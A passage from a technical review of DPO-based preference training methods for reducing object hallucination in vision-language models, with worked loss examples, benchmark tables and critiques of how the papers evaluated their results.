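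Suppose training raises the log-probability of "milk" by 1.0, lowers that of "juice" by 1.5, and changes nothing else. The winner's score rises by $5 \times 1.0 / 11 = 0.45$ and the loser's falls by $5 \times 1.5 / 11 = 0.68$. The value inside $\sigma$ is $0.5 \times (0.45 + 0.68) = 0.57$, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.449. With equal weights, the loss would fall only to 0.608.

The words before the correction cancel out in this calculation. "The middle shelf holds" follows the same text in both versions, so any change in its probability is the same for both. This always happens in plain DPO, and it happens in the weighted version when both answers have the same total weight. Plain DPO on correction pairs therefore already concentrates on the corrected word and whatever comes after it, so the weighting makes less difference.

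### Results against Muffin

RLHF-V differs from Muffin in more than its preference training. Before that stage, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on VQAv2, a large set of short questions with human answers, and stopped randomly cropping the training images.

The researchers tested the trained model on Object HalBench. They also had people mark each wrong passage, and the type of error, in 146 answers, of which 96 were answers to the MMHal-Bench questions and 50 were detailed descriptions. GPT-4 graded the LLaVA-Bench answers.

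| | Muffin | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions with an invented object (Object HalBench) | 50.5% | 12.2% |
| Invented share of mentioned objects (Object HalBench) | 24.5% | 7.5% |
| Answers with any hallucination (human labels) | 74.7% | 55.5% |
| Answers with an object error (human labels) | 33.6% | 21.9% |
| LLaVA-Bench, conversation | 89.3 | 93.1 |
| LLaVA-Bench, detailed description | 79.7 | 75.3 |
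| LLaVA-Bench, complex reasoning | 97.7 | 91.6 |

On the human labels, the number of answers with any hallucination fell from 109 to 81. This drop of 19 percentage points has a margin of error of about 11, so it is very probably real. Answers with an object error fell from 49 to 32, a drop of 12 points that only just exceeds its margin of 10. The 34.8% reduction in hallucination reported in the abstract is the relative fall in object errors. The relative fall for hallucinations of any kind was 26%, and more than half of RLHF-V's answers still contained one.

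Yu and colleagues also give a human hallucination rate for the MMHal-Bench questions alone. If it comes from the same labels as the overall rate, subtraction implies that 31 of RLHF-V's 50 descriptions (62%) had at least one error. RLHF-V's rate on Object HalBench, which counts only invented objects of COCO's 80 types, was 12.2%.

Two of the three LLaVA-Bench scores fell. Each score is based on only 30 questions, so the drops may be noise, but they don't support Yu and colleagues' conclusion that the model lost none of its helpfulness.

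### Taking the ablations apart

Yu and colleagues had people label answers from versions of the model with parts of the method removed. The last two columns use the same subtraction to split the answers with any hallucination into questions and descriptions.

| Version | Any hallucination | Object error | Position error | Number error | Questions (of 96) | Descriptions (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
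| Muffin | 74.7% | 33.6% | 16.4% | 26.0% | 66 | 43 |
| VQAv2 training only | 65.1% | 34.3% | 17.1% | 17.1% | 56 | 39 |
| With plain DPO | 57.5% | 21.9% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 52 | 32 |
| With weighted DPO (RLHF-V) | 55.5% | 21.9% | 7.5% | 14.4% | 50 | 31 |

Supervised training on VQAv2, which uses no preference pairs, accounts for 14 of the 28 answers that became free of errors. It mainly reduced counting errors, perhaps because VQAv2 includes counting questions. Object and position errors fell only with preference training. Preference training did more for the descriptions, accounting for 8 of the 12 corrected, while VQAv2 training accounts for 10 of the 16 corrected answers to short questions.

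A later paper, *CHiP* (2025), starts from the VQAv2-trained version of Muffin and reports that 21.5% of that model's descriptions on Object HalBench had an invented object. Plain DPO on about 5,000 pairs from a larger release of the RLHF-V data reduced that to 13.1%. If the figures in *CHiP* and *RLHF-V* are comparable, about three-quarters of the fall from 50.5% to 12.2% came before any preference training.

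Oddly, VQAv2 training more than halved invented objects on Object HalBench but left object errors unchanged on the human test. Training on very short answers may have shortened the descriptions, which would lower the Object HalBench rate but matter less on the human test, which is made up mostly of short questions. Without the lengths of the descriptions, this is only a guess. Either way, the drop from 50.5% to 12.2% is a poor estimate of what the human corrections achieved.

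The weighted loss made little difference, beating plain DPO by three answers out of 146. The two versions had the same number of object errors, and the weighted one had six fewer answers with position errors but four more with number errors. *CHiP* uses a similar weighting as one of several additions to DPO. Removing the weighting raised the share of LLaVA-1.6's descriptions with an invented object from 4.9% to 8.6%, but with 300 images this difference is also within the margin of error.

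The evidence that cropping teaches a model to invent objects is no stronger. With cropping restored, 59.6% of answers had a hallucination, six more answers than without it. But object errors, the kind that cropping should cause, were slightly rarer (18.5%). Accuracy on VQAv2 itself did fall, from 80.0% to 77.1% on 107,000 questions.

### Corrections compared with rankings

Yu and colleagues tested whether corrections work better than comparisons by replacing their correction data with 2,200 of the human comparisons collected for LLaVA-RLHF. Hallucinations fell faster with the corrections, and 200 corrections worked about as well as all 2,200 comparisons.

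This comparison changes both the type of feedback and the model that wrote the answers. The corrections edit Muffin's answers, while the LLaVA-RLHF data ranks answers from a version of LLaVA, many of which Muffin would be unlikely to write. A fairer test would have had people rank pairs of Muffin's own answers.

Another result suggests that corrections help more when they are made to the model's own answers. Training LLaVA on the corrections to Muffin's answers lowered its hallucination rate by only 5.9% in relative terms, while the preference stage alone lowered Muffin's by 15%.

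### Did the model just say less?

Yu and colleagues did not hold answer length or coverage constant. The training pairs don't obviously favor short answers, since Li and colleagues found that the corrected answer was longer in about two-thirds of them. But the trained model's answers mention few objects, and GPT-4V's named 2.1 times as many.

In describing one kitchen photograph, for example, RLHF-V mentions only white walls, wood cabinets, a center island, a stove and a sink. GPT-4V adds the dots on the floor tiles, the ceiling lights and a green trash bin, but it also includes a range hood and a bottle that are not in the photograph.

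On AMBER, RLHF-V covers 46.1% of the objects in the image, the lowest of the twelve results listed in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* (2024). LLaVA-1.5 covers 51.0% and GPT-4V covers 67.1%. The same paper reports that RLHF-V scores 59.7 on a version of LLaVA-Bench with more varied images, below LLaVA-1.5's 72.5.

Preference training seems to have caused only a small part of the low coverage. *CHiP* reports AMBER results for two models before and after plain DPO on the RLHF-V pairs.

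| Model | Invented share of mentions | Coverage | Answers with an invented object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin, after VQAv2 training | 8.0% | 48.3% | 32.1% |
| The same, after DPO | 6.2% | 46.9% | 26.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 8.3% | 61.0% | 48.6% |
| The same, after DPO | 5.9% | 61.0% | 38.9% |

Muffin's coverage was already low after the supervised stage, and DPO lowered it by another 1.4 points. The LLaVA-1.6 result is better evidence that the corrections improve accuracy, because the model invented fewer objects while covering just as much of the image. It also answered more of HallusionBench's question pairs correctly (22.2%, up from 15.8%), which a model can't do just by saying less. However, its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench didn't improve (42.7% before, 43.8% after), and AMBER's captioning test covers only objects.

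Reporting caption lengths would not have been enough to show whether RLHF-V's improvement came from mentioning fewer objects. In Lee's experiment with other preference-trained models, early stopping at equal word count reproduced at most 22% of three models' improvement on CHAIR, far less than early stopping at equal coverage did. Making the trained models write more did not restore the missing objects, since at least 94% of the extra object mentions were repeats. Some newer work does compare models at matched coverage, including *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which trains LLaVA-1.5-7B on preference pairs.

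In an appendix experiment, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 1,200 detailed descriptions written by GPT-4V. The model then named 1.8 times as many objects, but it also hallucinated more. The share of answers with an object error rose from 21.9% to 45.2%, and the share with any hallucination rose from 55.5% to 75.3%, slightly above the original Muffin's rate. They conclude that training a model on examples far beyond what it can perceive teaches it to hallucinate. The result also suggests that RLHF-V's accuracy depended on naming only the few things it could recognize reliably.

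### Human labels for other models

The 146-answer test is also useful for the other models in it, because people checked the answers against the images.

| Model | Any hallucination | Object error | Position error | Number error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF | 72.6% | 37.7% | 17.8% | 18.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 61.0% | 30.8% | 17.8% | 17.1% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 61.0% | 34.9% | 16.4% | 15.8% |
| RLHF-V | 55.5% | 21.9% | 7.5% | 14.4% |
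| GPT-4V | 45.9% | 22.6% | 12.3% | 11.0% |

On the MMHal-Bench questions, people found hallucinations in 65.6% of LLaVA-RLHF's answers, compared with the 57% that GPT-4 had found in the model's own paper. Yu and colleagues did not test the model that LLaVA-RLHF started from, so we can't tell from these labels whether its RLHF stage helped.

The paper does not describe LLaVA-1.5 or Qwen-VL-Chat as trained on preferences. Each hallucinated in eight more answers than RLHF-V, a gap of 5.5 percentage points that could be due to chance. RLHF-V's advantage is clearer for hallucinations about position.

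GPT-4V and RLHF-V made object errors in about the same number of answers (33 and 32), but GPT-4V named twice as many objects, so each object it named was more likely to be there. GPT-4V also had far fewer faulty answers overall, and its errors were more concentrated. The worst 45.6% of its faulty answers contain three-quarters of its hallucinated passages, compared with 64.6% for RLHF-V.

### Objects that belong in the scene but aren't there

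A model shown a street may mention a person even if no one is there. Yu and colleagues tested for this with images of living rooms, kitchens, bathrooms and streets. For each scene, they took the ten most common objects and compared how often a model invented them across all the test images with how often it did so in images of that scene. The table shows both rates averaged over the four scenes, and the last column divides the scene rate by the overall rate.

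| Model | All images | Matching scene | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 21.8% | 31.0% | +9.2 | 1.42 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 18.3% | 23.5% | +5.2 | 1.28 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 21.3% | 26.2% | +5.0 | 1.23 |
| RLHF-V | 3.9% | 5.6% | +1.7 | 1.43 |
| GPT-4V | 5.7% | 10.8% | +5.0 | 1.88 |

Yu and colleagues conclude from the difference column that RLHF-V resists such associations better than GPT-4V, but RLHF-V invents these objects so rarely that its difference was bound to be small. In relative terms, its rate rose 43% in the matching scene, about the same as LLaVA-1.5's. In street scenes it doubled, from 2.3% to 4.6%, while GPT-4V's barely changed. So RLHF-V invents fewer objects everywhere, but there is no sign that it relies less on which objects usually appear together. Muffin isn't in this test either, so the test can't show how much the corrections contributed.

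### Human-labeled data since RLHF-V

Few later datasets use human labels. A 2025 survey by Yu and colleagues (a different team) lists 19 datasets for preference training and related methods, and people labeled only four of them: those of Gunjal and colleagues, LLaVA-RLHF, RLHF-V and *MM-RLHF*. Yu and colleagues knew of no public dataset with more than 200,000 examples that was labeled entirely by people.

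Some later projects borrowed the idea of correcting answers. According to the survey, annotators for Llama 3.1 rated answers on a seven-point scale and could edit the one they chose. For *MM-RLHF*, Zhang and colleagues mostly had annotators score and rank answers. But when all the answers to a question were equally bad, the annotators wrote a correct one, and when all were equally good, they added errors to one to create a worse answer for comparison.

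Other researchers used models to make the corrections. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, one model finds the wrong passages and LLaVA rewrites them. DPO on pairs of original and rewritten answers, with extra weight for severe errors, cut the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions with an invented object from 46.3% to 5.3%, while coverage on AMBER fell from 51.0% to 47.3%. When LLaVA rewrote the answers without the errors being marked first, the rate fell only to 42.1%. Most of the benefit therefore came from locating the mistakes, which people did in RLHF-V.

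Cost is the main reason for the switch. According to the same paper, 16,000 preference pairs cost $4,800 with human labelers and $600 with its own method. Human labeling comes to 30 cents a pair, which is what Sun and colleagues paid for a quick choice between two answers. Checking a whole description against the image and rewriting the mistakes would probably cost more.

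## OPA-DPO: preference pairs built from the model's own answers

Researchers who do without human labels use models to write the winning answer, write the losing one or choose between the two.

*Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2024), an Apple study, describes how two widely used datasets were built. For VLFeedback, twelve models answered the same prompts and GPT-4V graded the answers, producing about 80,000 examples. For POVID, GPT-4V made the losing answers by inserting errors into 17,000 answers from LLaVA's fine-tuning data.

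In RLAIF-V (2024), the model being trained writes both answers. A stronger open model, LLaVA-NeXT, checks each statement in them separately, and the answer with fewer errors is preferred. For two descriptions of the open fridge, it would check the milk, the strawberries and the orange juice one by one. Checking one item is easier than judging a whole paragraph, so even a fairly weak checker may give useful labels. But if both answers mention the orange juice, the pair doesn't discourage the model from mentioning it.

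Pairs made by editing have a different weakness, which is that a reward model trained on them may learn to spot edited text instead of errors. Amirloo and colleagues trained a reward model on POVID, and it picked the winner in 99% of new POVID pairs but only 24% of RLHF-V pairs. A reward model trained on RLHF-V picked the winner in 86% of RLHF-V pairs and 12% of POVID pairs. The edited answer is the loser in POVID and the winner in RLHF-V, so a model that had learned to spot edits would do well on the dataset it was trained on and fall below the 50% expected from guessing on the other.

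### Why DPO learns little from an unlikely answer

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that DPO depends heavily on on-policy data, meaning answers the model being trained would be likely to generate itself. A correction by a person or by GPT-4V may be accurate but worded in a way the model would almost never generate.

Part of the argument concerns the penalty for drifting from the reference model, under which the optimal solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, one extra point of reward makes an answer $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely relative to a rival. With that extra point, a correct answer that is 1,000 times less likely than a wrong one under the reference model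 becomes about 22 times more likely, but one that is $10^{20}$ times less likely remains more than $10^{15}$ times less likely.

The DPO loss adds to the problem because it measures only how much each probability has changed. Suppose the model's usual answers have probabilities around $10^{-20}$, and an expert's rewrite has a probability of $10^{-40}$. Training raises the rewrite to $10^{-30}$ and leaves the losing answer alone. The value inside $\sigma$ is now

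$$0.1 \times \ln\frac{10^{-30}}{10^{-40}} = 2.3$$

and the factor that scales the update has dropped from 0.5 to 0.09. The pair has almost stopped affecting the weights, yet the model is still ten billion times less likely to write the rewrite than one of its usual answers.

Yang and colleagues state that DPO can never learn such an answer. That is strictly true only if the reference model gives the answer zero probability, which language models don't do. Careful corrections also keep most of the original wording, so they are more likely than the rewrite in this example. But the paper's measurements support a milder claim, since plain DPO hardly changed the average log-probability per token on 200 heavily revised answers. DPO can still reduce hallucinations with such pairs by making the losing answers less likely.

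### The four steps of OPA-DPO

OPA stands for on-policy alignment. The method makes the corrections likely before DPO begins:

1. LLaVA-1.5 answers 4,800 prompts about images, choosing its words partly at random.
2. GPT-4V compares each answer with the image and a reference answer. It scores every sentence for accuracy and rewrites the faulty ones with as few changes as possible.
3. Supervised fine-tuning on the rewritten answers and the reference answers makes both more likely.
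4. DPO starts from this fine-tuned model and also uses it as the reference model. The rewritten answer and the reference answer each serve as a winner against LLaVA-1.5's original.

In one published example, LLaVA-1.5 mentions a potted plant in a living room. GPT-4V changes the plant to a vase with flowers and adds a sentence about the Christmas decorations, which LLaVA-1.5 had omitted. Yang and colleagues note that GPT-4V's feedback on this image also contains hallucinations.

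The DPO stage has two additions. One keeps the preferred answer's probability from falling, and the other, borrowed from mDPO, compares the same answer with an intact and a partly masked image. Without these additions, 15.1% of the 7B model's descriptions on AMBER got stuck repeating a phrase, compared with 0.6% with them. The loss also weights sentences by GPT-4V's scores. This is supposed to focus training on the errors, but the published weights are highest for sentences with no error. Removing the weights made little difference.

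Most of the model's change happens in step 3, which has no penalty for diverging from the original model. The average divergence per token was 0.28 after that step and 0.37 after DPO. With DPO alone, it was 0.04.

### Results from 4,800 examples

These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with RLAIF-V for comparison.

| Version | AMBER, invented share of mentions | AMBER, coverage | AMBER, answers with an invention | Object HalBench, answers with an invention |
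|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.7% | 51.6% | 34.7% | 55.7% |
| Supervised step only | 5.6% | 52.8% | 23.2% | 28.0% |
| DPO only | 3.8% | 48.0% | 22.6% | 23.0% |
| OPA-DPO | 2.2% | 47.9% | 11.6% | 13.0% |
| RLAIF-V | 3.0% | 50.4% | 16.2% | 16.0% |

The abstract reports an additional reduction of 13.26% on AMBER and 5.39% on Object HalBench over the previous best method. These figures match the difference between the OPA-DPO and RLAIF-V rates, divided by the untrained model's rate, for example $(16.2 - 11.6)/34.7 = 13.26\%$. In percentage points, the gaps are 4.6 and 3.0. The gap on AMBER, which has 1,004 images, is probably real, but the gap on Object HalBench, which has 300, could easily be due to chance. RLAIF-V does slightly better on Object HalBench's mention-level rate (3.70% against 4.25%) and on MMHal-Bench, where 38% of its answers contain a hallucination, against 45% for OPA-DPO.

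The paper also contrasts its 4,800 examples with RLAIF-V's 16,000. But OPA-DPO's reference answers are preferred answers taken from the RLAIF-V data, so they had already been through one round of machine checking before GPT-4V added its corrections.

Adding the supervised step to DPO cut the response-level hallucination rate on AMBER from 22.6% to 11.6% with almost no change in coverage. This is good evidence that the model became more accurate about objects rather than just mentioning fewer of them. It is weaker evidence for the on-policy explanation, because the step also adds training on accurate answers, which helps by itself. A cleaner test would be to fine-tune on different accurate answers first and then run DPO on the same pairs.

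The supervised step alone reduced hallucinations without lowering coverage. Yu and colleagues had found the opposite when they fine-tuned RLHF-V's model on GPT-4V's detailed descriptions. Many of OPA-DPO's training answers were light edits of what the model had already written, which may explain the difference. The preference stage then cut hallucinations further, but coverage fell by about 5 points.

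OPA-DPO training also made the model more cautious on yes-or-no questions. On the adversarial version of POPE, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6% while precision rose from 89.1% to 95.6%. These figures imply that the model said yes for 3.1% of absent objects, down from 9.7%, but for only 68.3% of objects that were present, down from 79.6%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge a "slightly conservative strategy" and give the example of a photograph of a young man on concrete steps looking at his phone. The trained 13B model mentions the graffiti on the steps but not the phone.

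### Apple's comparison of data and method

Published methods usually differ in data, starting model and training method at once. Amirloo and colleagues used LLaVA-1.6-7B throughout and varied the data and training method separately. They also gave the MMHal-Bench judge the images.

The OPA-DPO paper first compares DPO training on three datasets, each cut to 5,000 pairs. Training on RLHF-V's human corrections gave the best MMHal-Bench average (3.35, up from 2.75 without training), ahead of VLFeedback (3.00) and POVID (2.93). But it also lowered coverage of COCO objects from 68.1% to 64.7% and the LLaVA-Bench score from 80.9 to 72.1. Training on POVID's inserted errors raised coverage to 71.8%.

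Next they tested whether the winning answers need to come from a strong model. GPT-4 made the losing answers by inserting errors. Training on winning answers from GPT-4V gave an average MMHal-Bench score of 3.02, and training on winning answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a weaker model than the one being trained, gave 3.01. The weaker model's answers led to slightly better results on LLaVA-Bench and coverage. This would fit the on-policy argument if LLaVA-1.5's wording is closer than GPT-4V's to what LLaVA-1.6 would write, but the study didn't measure this.

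The most direct test of on-policy data replaced the fixed preference pairs with pairs built during training. The model generated new answers to the same prompts, and a larger model, LLaVA-1.6-34B, chose between them.

| Prompts from | Answers | POPE | MMHal-Bench (0 to 6) | LLaVA-Bench | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 86.4 | 2.75 | 80.9 | 68.1% |
| POVID | Fixed pairs | 88.1 | 3.07 | 78.6 | 73.5% |
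| POVID | Fresh | 86.5 | 2.94 | 82.6 | 68.5% |
| RLHF-V | Fixed pairs | 83.9 | 3.26 | 70.6 | 64.3% |
| RLHF-V | Fresh | 85.4 | 3.27 | 79.7 | 68.1% |

Fresh answers did not clearly reduce hallucination more than fixed pairs, and with POVID's prompts they did slightly worse on both hallucination tests. But they did less damage to other scores. With RLHF-V's prompts, coverage recovered, as did most of the LLaVA-Bench score. These results don't support the idea that on-policy data is always better, although POVID's pairs are not fully off-policy because their preferred answers come from data LLaVA had already trained on.

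Small differences in the table mean little because the untrained model's LLaVA-Bench score is 80.9 in most of the paper's tables but 79.0 in one, and because the researchers report the best result from a search over training settings.

None of the three published datasets improved the model's score on MM-Vet, a test of knowledge and visual reasoning. The model scored 43.9 before DPO. After DPO on the full datasets, it scored 43.9 with VLFeedback, 40.6 with POVID and 37.2 with RLHF-V.

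### Pairs that are too easy

Amirloo and colleagues' trained model did worse when they inserted obvious errors into the losing answers than when they inserted plausible ones. *DA-DPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) attributes this kind of result to DPO's focus on pairs that are easy to tell apart.

The researchers used BPO, a set of 180,000 preference pairs in which the rejected answers come from weakened images and inserted errors. They held out a tenth of the pairs and sorted them by difficulty. One measure was how much better the preferred answer matched the image, as scored by CLIP. Another was how much more probability LLaVA assigned to the preferred answer than to the rejected one. During training, the gap between preferred and rejected answers grew much faster for the easy pairs.

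Qiu and colleagues call this overfitting, but a model can separate easy held-out pairs well without having memorized anything. The loss of general ability is better evidence of a problem. In this table, GQA and SEED-Bench test general visual question answering.

| Model | Training | AMBER, answers with an invention | AMBER, coverage | GQA | SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 36.4% | 51.0% | 62.0% | 66.1% |
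| | DPO | 35.7% | 58.4% | 45.3% | 57.8% |
| | DA-DPO | 28.0% | 57.4% | 59.8% | 64.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | None | 33.9% | 52.4% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| | DPO | 45.7% | 61.9% | 60.9% | 53.5% |
| | DA-DPO | 32.2% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 61.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | None | 70.4% | 74.8% | 59.6% | 75.8% |
| | DPO | 59.0% | 66.5% | 55.0% | 73.7% |
| | DA-DPO | 51.8% | 64.1% | 59.2% | 75.6% |

DPO lowered both general scores for all three models, and DA-DPO recovered part of the loss each time. The 7B comparison is the least reliable because its DPO row comes from a model that BPO's developers released, which may have been trained with different settings. Coverage rose for both LLaVA-1.5 models, so preference training doesn't always make a model say less.

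DA-DPO gives easy pairs a larger $\beta$, up to twice the usual value, to limit their influence. *MM-RLHF* also gives clear-cut pairs a larger $\beta$, but to increase their influence. A larger $\beta$ can have both effects, because it makes a pair count for more early in training and much less later. If $\Delta$ is how much the preferred answer has gained on the rejected one in log-probability, the pair's gradient is scaled by $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. At the start, when $\Delta = 0$, this factor is 0.10 for $\beta = 0.2$ and 0.20 for $\beta = 0.4$. At $\Delta = 10$, the corresponding values are 0.024 and 0.007.

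Training on the hardest pairs does not always work best. Qiu and colleagues trained on one quarter of the data at a time and measured the share of answers on Object HalBench that contained invented objects. When CLIP was used to measure difficulty, the easiest quarter lowered this rate only from 54.7% to 52.7%, while the hardest lowered it to 41.3%. When LLaVA was used instead, the second-hardest quarter did best, at 42.3%, and the hardest reached only 46.7%. They suspect that the hardest quarter includes mislabeled pairs, in which the rejected answer is right. Removing the easiest half of the data gave a rate of 42.7%, almost the same as the 43.3% from ordinary DPO.

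The problem also occurred with human labels. After plain DPO on the 10,000 human comparisons from LLaVA-RLHF, 58.3% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers on Object HalBench contained an invented object, no better than before training. DA-DPO on the same comparisons lowered the rate to 48.0%.

### CHAIR-DPO: choosing the winner by the metric

CHAIR-DPO, the method in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, builds preference pairs without people or a judge model. The model writes two answers, and an object detector lists which of COCO's 80 object types are in the image. The answer with the lower mention-level CHAIR rate, based on that list, becomes the preferred answer. Discarding ties removed nearly 90% of the data and left about 70,000 pairs for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

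| $\beta$ | COCO, answers with an invention | Object HalBench, same | AMBER, same | AMBER, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50.6% | 47.4% | 35.0% | 51.7% |
| 0.5 | 20.8% | 20.1% | 18.4% | 48.7% |
| 0.3 | 16.4% | 13.1% | 16.2% | 47.4% |
| 0.2 | 14.4% | 8.6% | 14.7% | 46.6% |

A smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference model, and as it does, both hallucinations and coverage fall.

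The COCO result proves little by itself, because CHAIR was also used to choose the training pairs and the final version of the model. Object HalBench uses a language model to find objects but checks them against the same 80 types. A high score on either test shows that DPO optimized its training target. Amirloo and colleagues warn that a CHAIR gain also depends on which hallucinations the metric can detect, so it can't be credited entirely to a better model.

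CHAIR also doesn't penalize omissions, so the preferred answer may just be the one that names fewer objects. An answer can be rejected for correctly naming an object that the detector missed, because CHAIR counts that object as invented.

AMBER is a more independent test because it has its own images and object lists. Much of the improvement carries over to it. The share of answers with an invented object fell by 58% on AMBER, compared with 72% on COCO and 82% on Object HalBench. The share of mentioned objects that were invented fell from 7.6% to 3.0% on AMBER. If we treat these averages as totals, the model named about a tenth fewer real objects and two-thirds fewer invented ones.

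That looks like better judgment about which objects to mention, but Lee found that stopping early can produce much of the same effect. CHAIR-DPO reports no comparison at equal coverage, so the size of the real improvement is unknown. Some of the changes do correct errors rather than omit objects. For example, LLaVA-MORE-8B, another model in the study, described a man leaping for a yellow frisbee before training and correctly called the object a volleyball afterward.

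The effect on general ability depended on the starting model. With $\beta = 0.2$, LLaVA-1.5-7B's score rose from 34.2% to 35.2% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions, and fell from 56.4% to 54.7% on AI2D, which tests diagram understanding. LLaVA-MORE-8B's scores fell by 2.6 and 2.8 points on the same two tests.

### Retests under one protocol

Researchers often copy competitors' results from earlier papers, which can make the same method look good or useless. One example is HA-DPO, a 2023 method that trains on GPT-4's corrections. Three papers report these AMBER figures for HA-DPO and for LLaVA-1.5-7B without preference training.

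| Paper | Untrained, answers with an invention | HA-DPO, same | HA-DPO, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR-DPO | 35.0% | 30.9% | 49.8% |
| OPA-DPO | 34.7% | 35.6% | 52.1% |
| DA-DPO | 36.4% | 19.7% | 33.6% |

Results from three papers differ on whether HA-DPO helps a little, a great deal or not at all. Only Yang and colleagues, who found no benefit, state that they retested the released model.

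Even retests of the same model give different results. Yang and colleagues found an invented object in 16.0% of the Object HalBench answers from RLAIF-V's public model, while Cui and colleagues found one in 8.3% when they tested it for *DreamRealm* in 2026. Both used 300 images and the scoring program from *RLHF-V*. The 7.7-point difference is more than twice OPA-DPO's reported lead over RLAIF-V on that test.

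For *DreamRealm*, Cui and colleagues reran eleven methods under a common protocol, using public models where available and their own reproductions otherwise. The methods start from different models, but five use LLaVA-1.5-7B. One of these five, the contrastive decoding method VCD, does not change the model's weights, so it is the closest available substitute for the original model, which they did not test.

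| Method | HallusionBench, accuracy | MMVP, both in the pair | MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination | Object HalBench, answers with an invention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 47.2% | 34.0% | 54.2% | 44.3% |
| IRIS | 46.8% | 29.3% | 52.1% | 40.3% |
| C²-DPO | 46.0% | 32.0% | 44.8% | 16.7% |
| SymMPO | 41.9% | 29.3% | 56.3% | 15.7% |
| RLAIF-V | 55.0% | 24.7% | 39.6% | 8.3% |

Three of the four trained models invented far fewer objects in their descriptions than the model with VCD, but none did better on MMVP's pairs of similar images. RLAIF-V did worst on those pairs but best on HallusionBench and MMHal-Bench, so its training seems to have helped with more than just naming objects.

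The same study tested a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, before and after training it in several ways. The study's own dataset, RealmSet, adds edited images for which the model's wrong answers about the original images are correct. RealmMatch is the study's method for training on these edited images.

| Training of Qwen3.5-9B | HallusionBench, accuracy | MMVP, both in the pair | CV-Bench-2D | Object HalBench, answers with an invention |
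|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 63.3% | 82.2% | 30.3% |
| Supervised, original images only | 62.2% | 62.7% | 79.6% | 11.0% |
| DPO on RealmSet | 69.1% | 74.0% | 78.8% | 11.3% |
| RealmMatch on RealmSet | 80.0% | 74.7% | 82.9% | 8.7% |

Supervised training on the original images cut invented objects on Object HalBench by almost two-thirds but lowered HallusionBench accuracy by 9 points. DPO cut invented objects by about as much and improved the MMVP score, but it lowered the score on CV-Bench-2D, a test of general visual perception, by 3 points. Invented objects on Object HalBench can therefore fall sharply without preference pairs, and without the model getting better at answering questions about images. The study does not measure coverage, so it can't show how much of the drop came from naming fewer objects.

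## mDPO: does preference training teach the model to use the image?

A model can lower the DPO loss by learning what kind of wording is usually preferred, whatever the image shows. *mDPO* (2024) describes testing for this by removing the images from the training pairs and measuring how much worse the trained model gets.

The researchers trained two versions of Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open model, on the same preference pairs, one with the images and one without. They tested both on MMHal-Bench with its images included. Bunny's average rating was 2.11 out of 6 before this training and 2.28 after ordinary DPO with images. The score of the version trained without images appears only in a chart, but the paper describes it as similar or even slightly better.

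Ordinary DPO worked no worse on Bunny when the photographs were left out of training, which suggests that it hadn't taught Bunny to check answers against the photograph. Bunny could apparently learn the same things from the text of the questions and answers. *mDPO* calls this an unconditional preference, meaning a preference for one answer that doesn't depend on the image. Li and colleagues later found something similar in reward models, which picked the preferred answer almost as often without the images as with them.

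One weakness of the test is that ordinary DPO raised Bunny's rating by only 0.17. With 96 questions, a difference has to reach about 0.4 or 0.5 before chance is an unlikely explanation, so there was hardly any benefit to lose. The test also covers only what training added, so Bunny may still use the image when it answers, as it did before training.

### Two added terms

mDPO keeps the ordinary DPO loss and adds two terms. The first compares the same good answer under two images, the true one $I$ and a damaged one $I^-$:

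$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid I, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid I, x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid I^-, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid I^-, x)}\right)\right]$$

The damaged image is a random crop that keeps at most a fifth of the photograph. The same answer is paired with both images, so its wording can't lower this term. The term falls only if training raises the answer's probability more with the true image than with the crop.

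Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference model assigns the accurate answer about the fridge a log-probability of −42 with the full photograph and −50 with a crop that shows only the milk.

| | Full photograph | Crop | Value inside $\sigma$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −42 | −50 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Model learns the wording | −40 | −48 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Model learns to rely on the photograph | −40 | −56 | 0.8 | 0.371 |

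In the second row, the model has come to favor plain lists regardless of what the picture shows. Ordinary DPO would reward that, but the image term doesn't change. In the third row, the answer has become more likely with the full photograph and less likely when most of it is removed, so the loss falls.

The second added term keeps the good answer's probability from dropping:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid I, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid I, x)}\right)\right]$$

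The anchor term deals with the flaw in DPO shown by the first fridge example, where outcome B had a lower DPO loss than outcome A (0.287 against 0.403) even though the accurate answer became less likely in B. The anchor term is 0.598 for outcome A and 0.798 for outcome B. Adding it to the DPO loss gives totals of 1.001 for A and 1.085 for B, so A now has the lower loss.

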